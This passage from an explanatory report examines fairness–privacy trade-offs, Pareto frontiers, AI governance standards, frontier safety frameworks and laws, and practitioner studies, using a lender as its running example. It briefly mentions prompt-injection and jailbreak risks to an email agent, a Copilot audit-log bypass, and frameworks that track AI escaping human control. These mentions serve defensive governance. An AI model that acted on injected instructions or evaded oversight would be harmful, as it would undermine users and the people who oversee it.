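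The number of new loans the lender needs is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the best candidate and its rivals. If Δ is a tenth as large, the lender needs about ten times as many loans. Simply comparing the candidates' errors on the new loans may take a hundred times as many. Kostin and colleagues proved that no method can reliably do much better than the tenfold increase. Causal knowledge therefore helps most when the new region differs sharply from the old ones, because a wrong guess then produces a much worse model.

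Even with a complete and correct graph, the lender would still have to decide which routes are unfair. Suppose one group earns less because employers discriminated against it. Low income still makes repayment harder. Using the same graph, one lender might call the route through income legitimate and refuse more applicants from the group, while another might call it unfair and accept more defaults.

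The answer can also depend on what the prediction is for. A hospital might be right to ignore insurance type when deciding whom to admit, but wrong to ignore it when deciding who needs a follow-up visit, if poorly insured patients get less care at home. Binkyte and colleagues accept that people may consider it unfair to rely on a real cause, and that some conflicts will remain. They think a graph at least makes the moral choice visible, which is a more modest benefit than being "the solution", as their title calls causality.

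### What is provably impossible

Some conflicts cannot be removed, however well a developer understands their causes. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates between groups, even for a learner that knows the whole population. Their best-known theorem, as stated in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021), is that no classifier can satisfy both differential privacy with δ = 0 and equal opportunity while being more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer.

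In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal found a gap in the earlier proof and gave a short proof of a stronger result. The new result covers most common group fairness metrics and applies even when only approximate fairness is required.

1. Suppose a training method could produce a certain model from one dataset but never from a neighbouring one. Its probability would be above zero in the first case and zero in the second. With δ = 0, privacy forbids this, because e^ε × 0 is still 0.
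2. A chain of small changes connects any dataset to any other. A model that the method could produce from one dataset is therefore a model it could produce from all of them.
3. Any model that is not constant is badly unfair to some population. Take a kind of applicant it refuses and a kind it approves, from different groups. Imagine a population in which nearly all of the refused kind would repay and nearly all of the approved kind would default.
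4. A method that guarantees fairness for every population can therefore produce only constant models, such as one that refuses everyone.

The theorem depends on δ being zero, on the method having to work for every possible population, and on fairness being guaranteed on every run. It still holds if fairness need only be approximate, but not if a small chance of an unfair model is allowed. Cummings and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that is private, useful and approximately fair with high probability.

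A positive δ also breaks the first step of the proof, since a model can then have a tiny probability under one dataset and none under its neighbour. DP-SGD has a positive δ, so the theorem does not apply to models trained with it. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski et al., 2019) presents two methods for this looser kind of privacy. The methods still require trade-offs among fairness, privacy and accuracy, but these are less severe if the model can use people's group membership when making decisions, which may be illegal for a lender.

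*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some populations exact equal opportunity rules out any useful accuracy, even without a privacy requirement.

A positive δ does not remove every limit either. In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) studied populations with a few common kinds of people and many rare ones. They considered private methods with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that make no mistakes on any kind they have seen more than once. For some populations, such a method has an overall error rate of at most 2.5%, but its error rate on the rare kinds is at least 50 percentage points higher.

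The inequality comes from a shortage of records. If ε is 0.1, δ is very small and both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, a private model must have more than a one in six chance of being wrong about any kind of person who appears fewer than six times in its training data. Much stricter privacy can restore equality by making the model inaccurate for everyone. In a test on artificial data, the classifiers with the strictest privacy treated the groups similarly but were right only about 60% of the time.

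The one-in-six figure also assumes that knowing the outcome for one kind of person reveals nothing about any other kind. That is probably too pessimistic for credit data, because missed payments are a bad sign in most groups. Causal knowledge could help by identifying what the groups have in common.

Another limit applies without any privacy requirement. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, considers a group whose outcomes nobody can predict perfectly from the available information. Let ρ be everyone else's error rate divided by this group's. When ρ is at most 1,

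overall error ≥ ρ × (lowest achievable error in the harder group)

Suppose 10% of a lender's applicants have short credit histories, and any model will be wrong about at least 20% of them. For everyone else, the lowest achievable error rate is 5%. The most accurate model then has an overall error rate of 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%. If both groups must have the same error rate, the overall rate must be at least 20%. The lender could achieve this only by making worse decisions about the other 90%, which helps nobody. It would do better to collect more information, such as records of rent payments, which might bring the 20% down.

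Than also shows that a model too simple to capture one group's pattern can remain less accurate for that group no matter how much data it has. A lender that follows Rudin's advice to use a simple scorecard should therefore check the scorecard's errors for each group.

### How common the conflicts are

These theorems cover only a few combinations under stated conditions. Cresswell infers more broadly that harmful interactions are "commonplace and pervasive", because the review considered only one standard fix for each concern and still found such interactions between every pair.

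A reviewer could probably find conflicts between every pair of concerns, in both directions, even if conflicts were fairly rare. Five concerns make ten pairs, and a fix for either concern in a pair might harm the other, which gives 20 directions to test. If researchers had run 50 independent experiments in each direction, and the fix did harm in only 10% of them, the chance of at least one harmful result in a given direction would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The chance of at least one in every direction would be about 90%. Limiting the search to one fix per concern leaves less room for picking convenient examples, but it does not solve this problem, because researchers have tested fixes such as DP-SGD many times.

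The list is also incomplete, since Cresswell gives no example of a fairness fix that makes explanations worse. Kemmerzell and Schreiner found one in experiments on photographs of faces, so the omission is more a weakness of the review than a reason to doubt the claim.

A list of conflicts also doesn't show how large each one is, since an interaction that lowers performance by a tenth of a percentage point counts as much as one that ruins the model. Cresswell advises practitioners to estimate how likely and how severe each interaction is, and accepts that they may decide to tolerate a small one. To find out whether serious conflicts are common, researchers would have to apply the usual fixes to a representative set of systems and report every effect, good and bad. Cresswell's proposal for shared tests that measure many concerns at once would be a good start.

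Until then, the review justifies checking for side effects but not assuming they will be large. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that many different models are often almost equally accurate on the same task. A lender can sometimes find a fairer or simpler one among them without losing accuracy.

### The Pareto frontier

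Once the lender has made every improvement that doesn't worsen another goal, it can do better on one goal only by doing worse on another. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no available alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

The table shows six invented credit models. The gap is the difference between two groups in the share of good payers refused. Lower values of the gap and ε are better. Model F refuses everyone, so its decisions are correct only for the 15% of applicants who would default.

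| Model | Accuracy | Gap | ε | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 6 points | 8 | Yes |
| B | 89% | 3 points | 8 | Yes |
| C | 87% | 4 points | 2 | Yes |
| D | 86% | 5 points | 8 | No: B is more accurate and fairer, and equally private |
| E | 84% | 2 points | 2 | Yes |
| F | 15% | 0 points | 0 | Yes |

The lender can discard D without debating values. But the frontier doesn't determine which of the others to use, and it even includes F, because no other option matches it on fairness and privacy.

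To choose a model, the lender has to decide how much each goal matters. Leaving privacy aside, if it would give up w points of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point, it would rank the models by accuracy − w × gap. It would choose A if w is 0.2, since A scores 88.8 and B scores 88.4, but B if w is 0.5, since A then scores 87.0 and B scores 87.5. Nothing in the table determines w, and the people affected would probably disagree about it, because the lender loses money on extra defaults, the gap harms refused applicants, and past borrowers bear the privacy risk.

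The frontier depends on which models the lender has tried. If better data let the lender train a model with B's accuracy and gap at an ε of 2, both B and C would drop off the frontier. Causal methods would be valuable if they regularly produced improvements like this on real data, though the impossibility theorems limit how far any method can go. Measurement error also makes the frontier uncertain. An accuracy of 90% measured on 1,000 loans has a margin of error of about two points, so the lender might not be able to tell whether A is really more accurate than B.

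Cresswell advises organisations to rank their goals with a model's users and the people it will affect before they develop the model. A lender that ranks its goals after seeing the results could too easily pick priorities that favour the model it already prefers.

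## Standards, assessments and release decisions

A lender's ranking of its goals matters only if someone applies it before a system goes into use. Standards, assessments and audits are meant to ensure that someone does. They differ mainly in what they require, from writing down whom a system affects to giving an outsider access to the company's files.

### What each instrument makes people do

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, divides the work into four functions. At the lender, they might look like this:

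- **Govern:** Managers write policies, decide who answers for each system, and train staff.
- **Map:** The team responsible for the chat assistant records what it is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, for instance because it reads documents that strangers have written.
- **Measure:** The team chooses tests for those risks and runs them.
- **Manage:** Managers decide which risks to reduce, accept or avoid, and keep watching the system once it is in use.

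The framework sets no pass marks, and NIST does not certify anyone for following it.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, turns much the same work into requirements that an outside auditor can check. It covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to run its AI work. To earn a certificate, the lender would have to set objectives, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any shortcomings. It would also have to review a list of controls and justify any it left out. The auditor reads the documents, then checks whether staff follow them.

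Other instruments usually apply to one system at a time.

| Instrument | What someone has to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The team lists the people a system could help or harm, ideally before building it | Whether the team foresaw the right harms |
| Model card | The developer describes a model's uses, limits and test results | Anything the developer did not test |
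| System card | The developer describes the model together with its safeguards, and reports tests for serious risks | How the system behaves inside a customer's own software |
| Red-teaming | Commissioned attackers try to make the system fail | Attacks they did not think of |
| Outside audit | An independent examiner compares evidence with a stated standard | Whether the standard is strict enough |

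An impact assessment can identify people whom the product team would otherwise forget. Teams using Microsoft's template list every stakeholder in each intended use, with the benefits and harms to each. For the credit model, the lender would list applicants and loan officers, but also past borrowers, because the model might reveal that their records were in the training data.

### Microsoft's process from start to finish

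Microsoft has published enough about its process for readers to follow a product through it. The detailed rules come from Microsoft's public Responsible AI Standard (2022). The company has since rewritten the standard, so some details may have changed. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the new version and how reviews now work.

Under the 2022 rules, a product team completes an impact assessment and gets its reviewers' approval before development starts. The team updates the assessment at least once a year, when it adds a new use, and before each new stage of release. Employees now also answer a few factual questions about their product, and software assigns the requirements that apply.

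A product needs a closer look, called a Sensitive Uses review, if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The lender's credit model would meet the first condition if Microsoft had built it. The process relies on product teams to describe their own work correctly, so a team that misjudges its product could miss the review. Microsoft has added quality checks to reduce this risk.

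Between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through review before release, and more than 450 cases went through Sensitive Uses review. Over 30% of the sensitive cases involved agents or similar autonomy. Nearly 30% were systems for particular customers, and a tenth of those, about 14 cases, were in financial services.

According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), product teams generally red-team their own work, while a separate AI Red Team tests whatever the company considers high-risk. The AI Red Team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. Even if some covered several products, most of the 2,500 releases were probably red-teamed only by the teams that built them. Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms on general risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe ones such as weapons.

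Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went to Sensitive Uses review because it can act for its user. Reviewers worried mainly about jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content and mistakes. The team made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. A user who grants broad permission at the start may therefore never see a bad email before it goes out. Microsoft offered Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and released it generally in June. The case study reports that Cowork resisted attacks better, but gives no success rates.

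Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes tests in which the speech model Phi-4 Multimodal inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from people's voices in 27% of prompts. Instructing the model not to do so cut this to 0.4%, but a developer who builds on the model could leave the instruction out.

An acceptance rate can also make a product look better than it is. Smart Impression drafts the summary section of radiology reports, and by the end of its public trial radiologists were accepting half of its drafts unchanged. This shows that they found the drafts useful, but it is weaker evidence that the drafts were correct, because people often follow incorrect AI advice.

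### Who can stop a release

The 2022 standard requires each team to set its own release criteria. For systems that allocate loans, jobs or housing, the team has to choose the largest acceptable difference between groups in the rate at which people receive them, as the standard does not specify a number.

Missing a criterion does not automatically stop a release. If a team misses its fairness target, it has to reconsider the design, record any justifiable reasons for the gap, and tell customers about any that remains. The standard advises teams to consult a lawyer and acknowledges that "it is seldom clear how to make such trade-offs". If a system misses its criteria for human oversight, the team and its reviewers write a plan for managing the problem until they can fix it.

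If evidence shows that a system does not work for an intended use, the team must stop offering that use, close the gap or discontinue the system. If a system cannot meet the extra quality requirements for a sensitive use, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI decides what happens.

According to Microsoft's training course *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, senior leaders make the final decision on new, high-impact cases. An older copy of the course adds that reviewers have sometimes advised teams to abandon projects, and that in one case they refused to support a system's use in patrolling. Reviewers can therefore stop a project, but how often they do so cannot be determined from the number of reviews.

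The 2022 standard sets three detailed goals for fairness but gives privacy and security one line each, referring teams to separate company policies. A team could therefore meet its fairness target under one set of rules and its privacy target under another without anyone checking whether the changes made for one interfere with the other.

### A second track for severe risks

Developers of the most capable models also have frontier safety frameworks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks five capabilities: helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, helping with serious cyberattacks, acting with advanced autonomy, escaping human control, and manipulating people on a large scale.

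1. Staff run general tests of abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering on the company's most advanced models. They do this during and after training, before release, and then at least every six months.
2. If a model shows frontier abilities, experts examine it more deeply. They give it tools and extra training to bring out its full ability, then rate each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical risk.
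3. Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium. A high or critical rating requires more safeguards and another assessment, until the rating falls to medium or below.
4. Executives responsible for AI governance make the final decision. If Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment.

The ratings depend on judgement. A model is a medium cyber risk if it partly automates phishing for an unskilled attacker, and a high risk if it gives a "meaningful uplift" to someone with low to medium skill who wants to carry out a highly disruptive attack. Microsoft has not yet defined levels for loss of control or manipulation, so it has no stated point at which either would hold back a release.

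Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has changed more. It reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in version 3.0, from February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

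In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky wrote that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, which had included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

As written, Microsoft's promise to pause is now firmer than Anthropic's. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Microsoft's own executives judge whether a risk is acceptable and the company, like Anthropic, can rewrite its framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, while Microsoft revised its framework once in its first year. Frequent revisions help a policy keep up with new models but make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any particular promise.

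Neither framework would help the lender much with fairness or explainability, because Microsoft's five capabilities include neither and Anthropic's policy is about catastrophes. Microsoft's framework treats bias as a risk that depends on where and how people use a model. Under it, Microsoft expects companies that build a model into products, as the lender does with its chat assistant, to do further testing.

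### The laws behind the frameworks

These frameworks began as voluntary promises, and GovAI notes that they became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The laws have since changed the frameworks. Microsoft's February 2026 revision added manipulation and loss of control after the EU finished its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and it matched the framework's scope to the new laws.

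| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | July 2025, as a voluntary way to meet duties under the AI Act |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | The same | Developers that sign; the safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk" |
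| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Write one and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state | Report to the state | Report to the AI Office |
| Outside check | No audit duty | No audit duty | Independent audit every year | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

The California, New York and Illinois laws share the same core design, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, even if the developer is based elsewhere. The deadline for reporting critical incidents is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

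The laws also share the frameworks' narrow focus. California defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving something like a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. A model that wrongly denied credit to 100,000 people would not count, although discrimination laws might apply.

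Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have experience and access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

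The Illinois law also requires frameworks to cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A check before release would miss such risks, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### The lender's release decision

The lender has no frontier model of its own, but it has to decide whether to put its credit model and its assistant into use. Cresswell offers practitioners six steps for such decisions:

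1. Before development, list the goals that matter and rank them, together with developers, users and the people the system will affect.
2. Give each goal a metric and, where possible, an automated test.
3. Work out in advance how a fix for one goal might affect the others.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe each harmful effect is.
5. After each fix, measure every goal again, not just accuracy.
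6. If goals conflict, settle the compromise by the ranking from the first step.

The table shows what the lender might write down after the first four steps. The thresholds are invented.

| Agenda | Metric | Threshold | Owner | If another threshold gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Difference between groups in the share of good payers the credit model refuses | At most 3 points | Head of fair lending | Accuracy gives way |
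| Privacy | The credit model's ε, counting all of a customer's loans as one record | At most 2 | Head of privacy | Accuracy gives way |
| Explainability | Share of counterfactual explanations that change the decision when staff rerun the application | 100% | Head of customer decisions | The lender keeps the explanation and checks salaries to deter fraud |
| Security | Forbidden actions the assistant takes in 1,000 prompt-injection attempts | 0 | Head of security | The assistant loses the tool involved, even if customers wait longer |
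| Safety | Payment changes the assistant mishandles in 30,000 realistic trials | 0 | Head of operations | Staff confirm every change until the assistant passes |
| None (usefulness) | The credit model's accuracy on past loans | At least 87%, or 80% if fairness or privacy requires it | Head of credit | Below 80%, the lender keeps its old model |

Suppose the lender's candidates are models A to E from the Pareto example. None of them meets every threshold. Model A misses the fairness and privacy thresholds, B misses the privacy threshold, and C misses the fairness threshold, with a gap of 4 points. D misses all three thresholds. E has a gap of 2 points and an ε of 2, but is only 84% accurate.

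The lender's ranking gives accuracy lower priority, so the lender chooses E. E makes 300 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applications than a model with exactly 87% accuracy would. The head of credit may reasonably object that C misses its target by only one point. Someone who owns none of the thresholds, such as the chief risk officer, should hear that objection and record the answer, because the table would constrain nobody if owners could waive their own thresholds.

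The objection might also be based on sampling error. If the lender tests each model on 1,000 good payers per group and refuses about 10% of them, the measured gap has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The true gap could then be above 3 points for E and below 3 points for C. A threshold therefore needs an accompanying sample size. To reduce the margin to 1 point, the lender would need about 6,900 good payers in each group.

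The lender cannot use the ranking to justify something illegal, such as separate cut-offs by race where the law forbids them. It also needs to revisit its release decision, because the assistant's supplier can update the underlying model without the lender changing anything. The lender should ask for notice of updates and rerun the security and safety tests after each one.

### What a certificate or checklist can prove

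Microsoft 365 Copilot received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in early 2025. According to Microsoft, an independent third party confirmed that the company applied the "necessary framework and capabilities to effectively manage risks". The certificate is useful evidence that Microsoft has working procedures, but it is not a test result for the product. The lender could probably earn the same certificate and still release model A, with its 6-point gap, if it had assessed and recorded the gap and decided to accept it.

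A sound process can also miss a fault. Microsoft's 2026 report describes how outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual trace in the audit log. Because of its good procedures, Microsoft had a separate log it could check. It searched more than 90 million records from that log, found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and fixed the problem.

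A completed checklist shows only that someone ticked the boxes. An auditor can check a sample, but the result has a margin of error. Suppose an auditor draws 50 of a company's 2,500 release files at random and finds all 50 complete. The auditor can then conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 6% of the files, or roughly 145, are incomplete, and even the complete files may contain badly chosen tests.

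If the Illinois audits mainly check whether developers follow their own frameworks, a developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that made precise promises. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft described by DLA Piper, would have the government license and oversee the auditors, though developers would still hire them. Licensing could make auditors more competent and independent, but it would not make a weak framework stricter.

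A buyer can learn more from a vendor by asking for the details in a table like the lender's: the metric, the threshold, the sample size, the result and the name of whoever approved any exception. These records are also useful after something goes wrong. If the lender had set a limit of 3 points, measured 6 and released the model anyway, a regulator could see from the file who made that decision and what they knew.

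## What studies of practitioners and companies find

A table of thresholds like the lender's works only if staff have the time, training and authority to apply it. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who build AI systems to find out whether they have these. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Some responsible AI work has become routine, but the people who do it still report that building and launching products takes priority.

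### What the 161 studies can show

Researchers interviewed people in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 interviewees per study. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26, but only two included controlled experiments. The evidence therefore consists mostly of what people say about their own work. An employee who wants to protect the company might describe testing as more regular than it is, while one whose team needs staff might describe it as more neglected.

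Only nine studies had participants from Asia. The review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another, so it is unclear how much of the evidence comes from one country. Most of the research concerns predictive systems like the lender's credit model. It may not describe work on chat assistants, or work inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which Deng and colleagues name as a gap.

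Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. All nine had published studies that met the inclusion criteria, so they know the field well but were partly reviewing their own work.

### More routine since 2023

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as part of their job. Those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment, and some found problems "by happenstance". Patchy documentation made it hard for one team to explain another's model.

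Studies from about 2023 onward describe companies with internal audits, set procedures for fairness tests and written goals for explainability. Some employees' performance targets now include documentation. Companies have also created specialised jobs, such as responsible AI engineers and policy analysts.

Part of this change may come from whom researchers chose to interview. Fairness specialists are likely to have a procedure for testing fairness, and there were fewer of them to interview in 2019. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is better evidence that attitudes changed than a comparison of different people, but it doesn't establish that their products improved.

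### Losing out to the product

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. A paper counts whether one participant complained of this or all of them did, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies do it. But the complaint appears throughout the period, including the years when the work became more professional.

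Managers assign engineers to building models, which leaves few people to test the models for bias or explain their outputs. Those who do the testing usually work to the product team's schedule and budget, and participants in two recent studies said they had time only for superficial checks. Leaders often resist the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners take on tasks outside their jobs to keep the work going, which the studies link to burnout, while others move to projects with more resources. Startups have the fewest resources for it, even when their staff think it matters.

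More than 100 papers describe guidance and tools as too general. A 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives found that companies struggled to apply published guidelines, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. Most fairness toolkits test a finished model's predictions and offer little help with earlier choices, such as what to predict or how to label the data.

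Some obstacles are conflicts between agendas. In every health-care study in the review, privacy and compliance rules made it hard for developers to share data with clinicians, who could have helped check the systems. Companies also struggle to recruit marginalised users for tests, partly because they may not collect the data that would identify these users.

A company that buys a model from another also faces what Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon", meaning that each company has a limited view of what the others did. The lender does not know how its supplier trained the chat assistant, and the supplier cannot see how the lender's customers use it. If the supplier wanted to test the assistant for bias, it might need sensitive data held by the lender.

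Practitioners have persuaded their leaders by pointing to long-term reputation, customers who ask for explanations, and regulation. Regulation can work before it takes effect, because the prospect of scrutiny leads companies to write policies and hire people. It works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments, where leaders are used to hearing about such risks.

### How practitioners and the public rank the agendas

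People's priorities matter more when resources are short. Four of the 161 papers compared how practitioners rank different concerns. Deng and colleagues report that privacy came first in all four, and they attribute this to privacy laws.

The evidence suggests that practitioners often put privacy near the top of their priorities, but not always first. In *AI Ethics* (2022), a survey of practitioners and lawmakers, transparency came first, accountability second with 71.7% and privacy third with 69.7%. Jakesch and colleagues do not report that practitioners put privacy first, and found that they rated it lower than the public did. Privacy, together with security, came up in 17 of the 21 interviews with designers and developers in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021). However, participants may have mentioned it because it causes trouble rather than because they prioritise it. One said that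 differential privacy can make models less useful.

The four surveys differ on fairness and transparency. Practitioners ranked both fairly high in the two older surveys, but below concerns such as reliability, safety and accountability in the two newer ones, from 2024 and 2025. The surveys reached different people in different settings, so the difference is not good evidence that practitioners have lost interest in fairness.

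*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) has the most detailed comparison of practitioners with the public. It reports a survey of a representative sample of Americans (516 people), a sample of online crowdworkers (607) and AI practitioners (140). These counts exclude inattentive participants.

Participants first picked the five most important of 12 values. Among the public, 76% chose safety, and over 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners put fairness, dignity and inclusiveness in their top five more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. But when participants rated each value separately, practitioners rated most of them, including fairness, slightly lower than the public did.

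Jakesch and colleagues then asked what developers should do when two values conflict. One scenario was a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. When participants were told that fairness might require collecting more sensitive data, most preferred to protect privacy, although this preference was weakest in the loan scenario. When fairness conflicted with performance, the public split almost evenly overall. Participants leaned towards fairness for the bank and towards performance for a medical system.

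The question did not mention safeguards such as restricted access and early deletion, which could change people's answers. Participants who had experienced discrimination were also more likely than others to choose fairness over privacy, and they may have more to lose if bias goes undetected. Both points weaken the result as a reason for a lender not to collect data on race, without which it would struggle to find discrimination.

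The practitioners in this survey were not typical of the profession, since 156 of the original 175 were recruited through a call on Twitter. About 52% of them leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and this political difference explained about 27% of the gap between the two groups over fairness. The survey also took place before ChatGPT was released, so both groups may rank the values differently now. As Jakesch and colleagues point out, even a current survey could not show which value should take priority.

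### Misused tools

Practitioners who care about an agenda may not know how to pursue it. More than 120 papers in the review report that practitioners, including those whose job is responsible AI, lack expertise or training. In several studies, practitioners did not understand the differences between common fairness metrics. In another, they lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy and federated learning.

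Deng and colleagues describe three kinds of misuse that follow:

- **Trusting explanations too much.** In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists relied on charts from explanation tools that they did not fully understand, and made up reasons why a model's suspicious behaviour was acceptable.
- **Picking favourable metrics.** Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that the model was fair.
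- **Deleting protected attributes.** In a 2022 study by Deng and colleagues, participants who considered sex a sensitive feature tried to remove bias by dropping or ignoring it, although other features can carry the same information.

These studies each share at least one author with the review, so they are not independent of it. But other researchers have since found similar overtrust in explanations.

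Because fairness metrics conflict, someone can nearly always find one that makes a system look fair. For the two groups of loan applicants compared earlier, an engineer could truthfully report that refusals were equally accurate in both groups and that approval rates satisfied the four-fifths rule, but leave out that good payers were refused more often in one group than in the other. The lender can prevent this by choosing its metric before anyone sees the results.

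Poor communication can make a misreading worse. Technical staff often have no training in presenting SHAP results or fairness audits to managers and compliance officers, who struggle to translate a policy into instructions an engineer can follow. If a data scientist misreads a chart, the manager who approves the release may be unable to spot the mistake.

Training would help, but people also need tools that fit their work. In 19 of the 161 papers, researchers proposed tools for a particular application, industry or stage of development, and they designed many of these tools with practitioners. One team worked with compliance specialists and developers on an impact assessment template that matched the EU's AI Act. Tools that calculate a metric could also explain what it measures and when it is suitable.

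### What companies report about themselves

Surveys of companies give a more positive picture than interviews with practitioners. Stanford HAI publishes results from a survey it ran with McKinsey in 2024 and 2025. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the latest round covered about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. Nobody checked their answers independently, and the sample excludes China. McKinsey also sells advice to companies, so it benefits if they decide to spend more on responsible AI.

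The share of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. Average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on McKinsey's four-level scale. At level 2 a company is integrating its responsible AI practices, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place. Asia-Pacific scored highest, at 2.5, while North America rose only from 2.1 to 2.2. The two years are not fully comparable, because McKinsey added control of AI agents to its maturity model in the latest round. Companies scored relatively low on this new element, so adding it probably did not inflate the rise.

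The table gives the percentage of companies in the same survey that considered each risk relevant and the percentage that were actively reducing it.

| Agenda and risk | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Reducing it, 2024 | Reducing it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: cybersecurity | 66 | 72 | 53 | 61 |
| Privacy: personal privacy | 60 | 54 | 46 | 44 |
| Explainability | 40 | 36 | 26 | 23 |
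| Fairness: equity and fairness | 34 | 30 | 29 | 22 |
| Safety: unintended actions by a system | Not asked | 44 | Not asked | 29 |
| Safety: physical safety | 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

More companies had policies in 2025, but fewer were working on fairness, explainability or privacy. A general policy on responsible AI is therefore weak evidence that a company works on any particular agenda. The low figures for physical safety are less worrying, because many of these companies probably have no AI system that could injure anyone.

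Knowledge and training gaps were the most common obstacle, named by 59%, up from 51%. Budgets came next at 48%, followed by regulatory uncertainty at 41% and technical limitations at 38%. Only 14% named a lack of executive support, which seems hard to reconcile with the complaints in the 161 studies. The difference may be due to who answered, since people who decide on AI investment are unlikely to list themselves as an obstacle, and an engineer may see a lack of support where they see a budget constraint.

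Privacy law still has more influence than any AI-specific rule. The GDPR affected responsible AI decisions at 60% of organisations, down from 65%, while the EU's AI Act affected them at 43%. ISO/IEC 42001 influenced 36% and NIST's framework 33%. The share of companies reporting no regulatory influence fell from 17% to 12%.

Organisations assign responsible AI to different departments. Information security, which in this survey includes privacy staff, had the main responsibility at 21% of organisations, and risk and compliance at 19%. Dedicated AI governance roles had it at 17%, up from 14%. Stanford HAI's summary reports this as 17% growth in such roles, but the survey measured which function was in charge, not how many people it employed. The share of organisations with no function in charge fell from 9% to 5%.

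Who owns AI governance could affect which agendas get attention. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, found that half of AI governance professionals work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and that there is no clear best practice for where to put them. An IAPP article describes privacy staff being given AI governance as one "large, undifferentiated assignment". These staff already know how to assess risks and supervise vendors, but they may not know how to compare error rates between groups or test an agent against prompt injection. The lender should therefore not assume that a good privacy officer can cover all five agendas.

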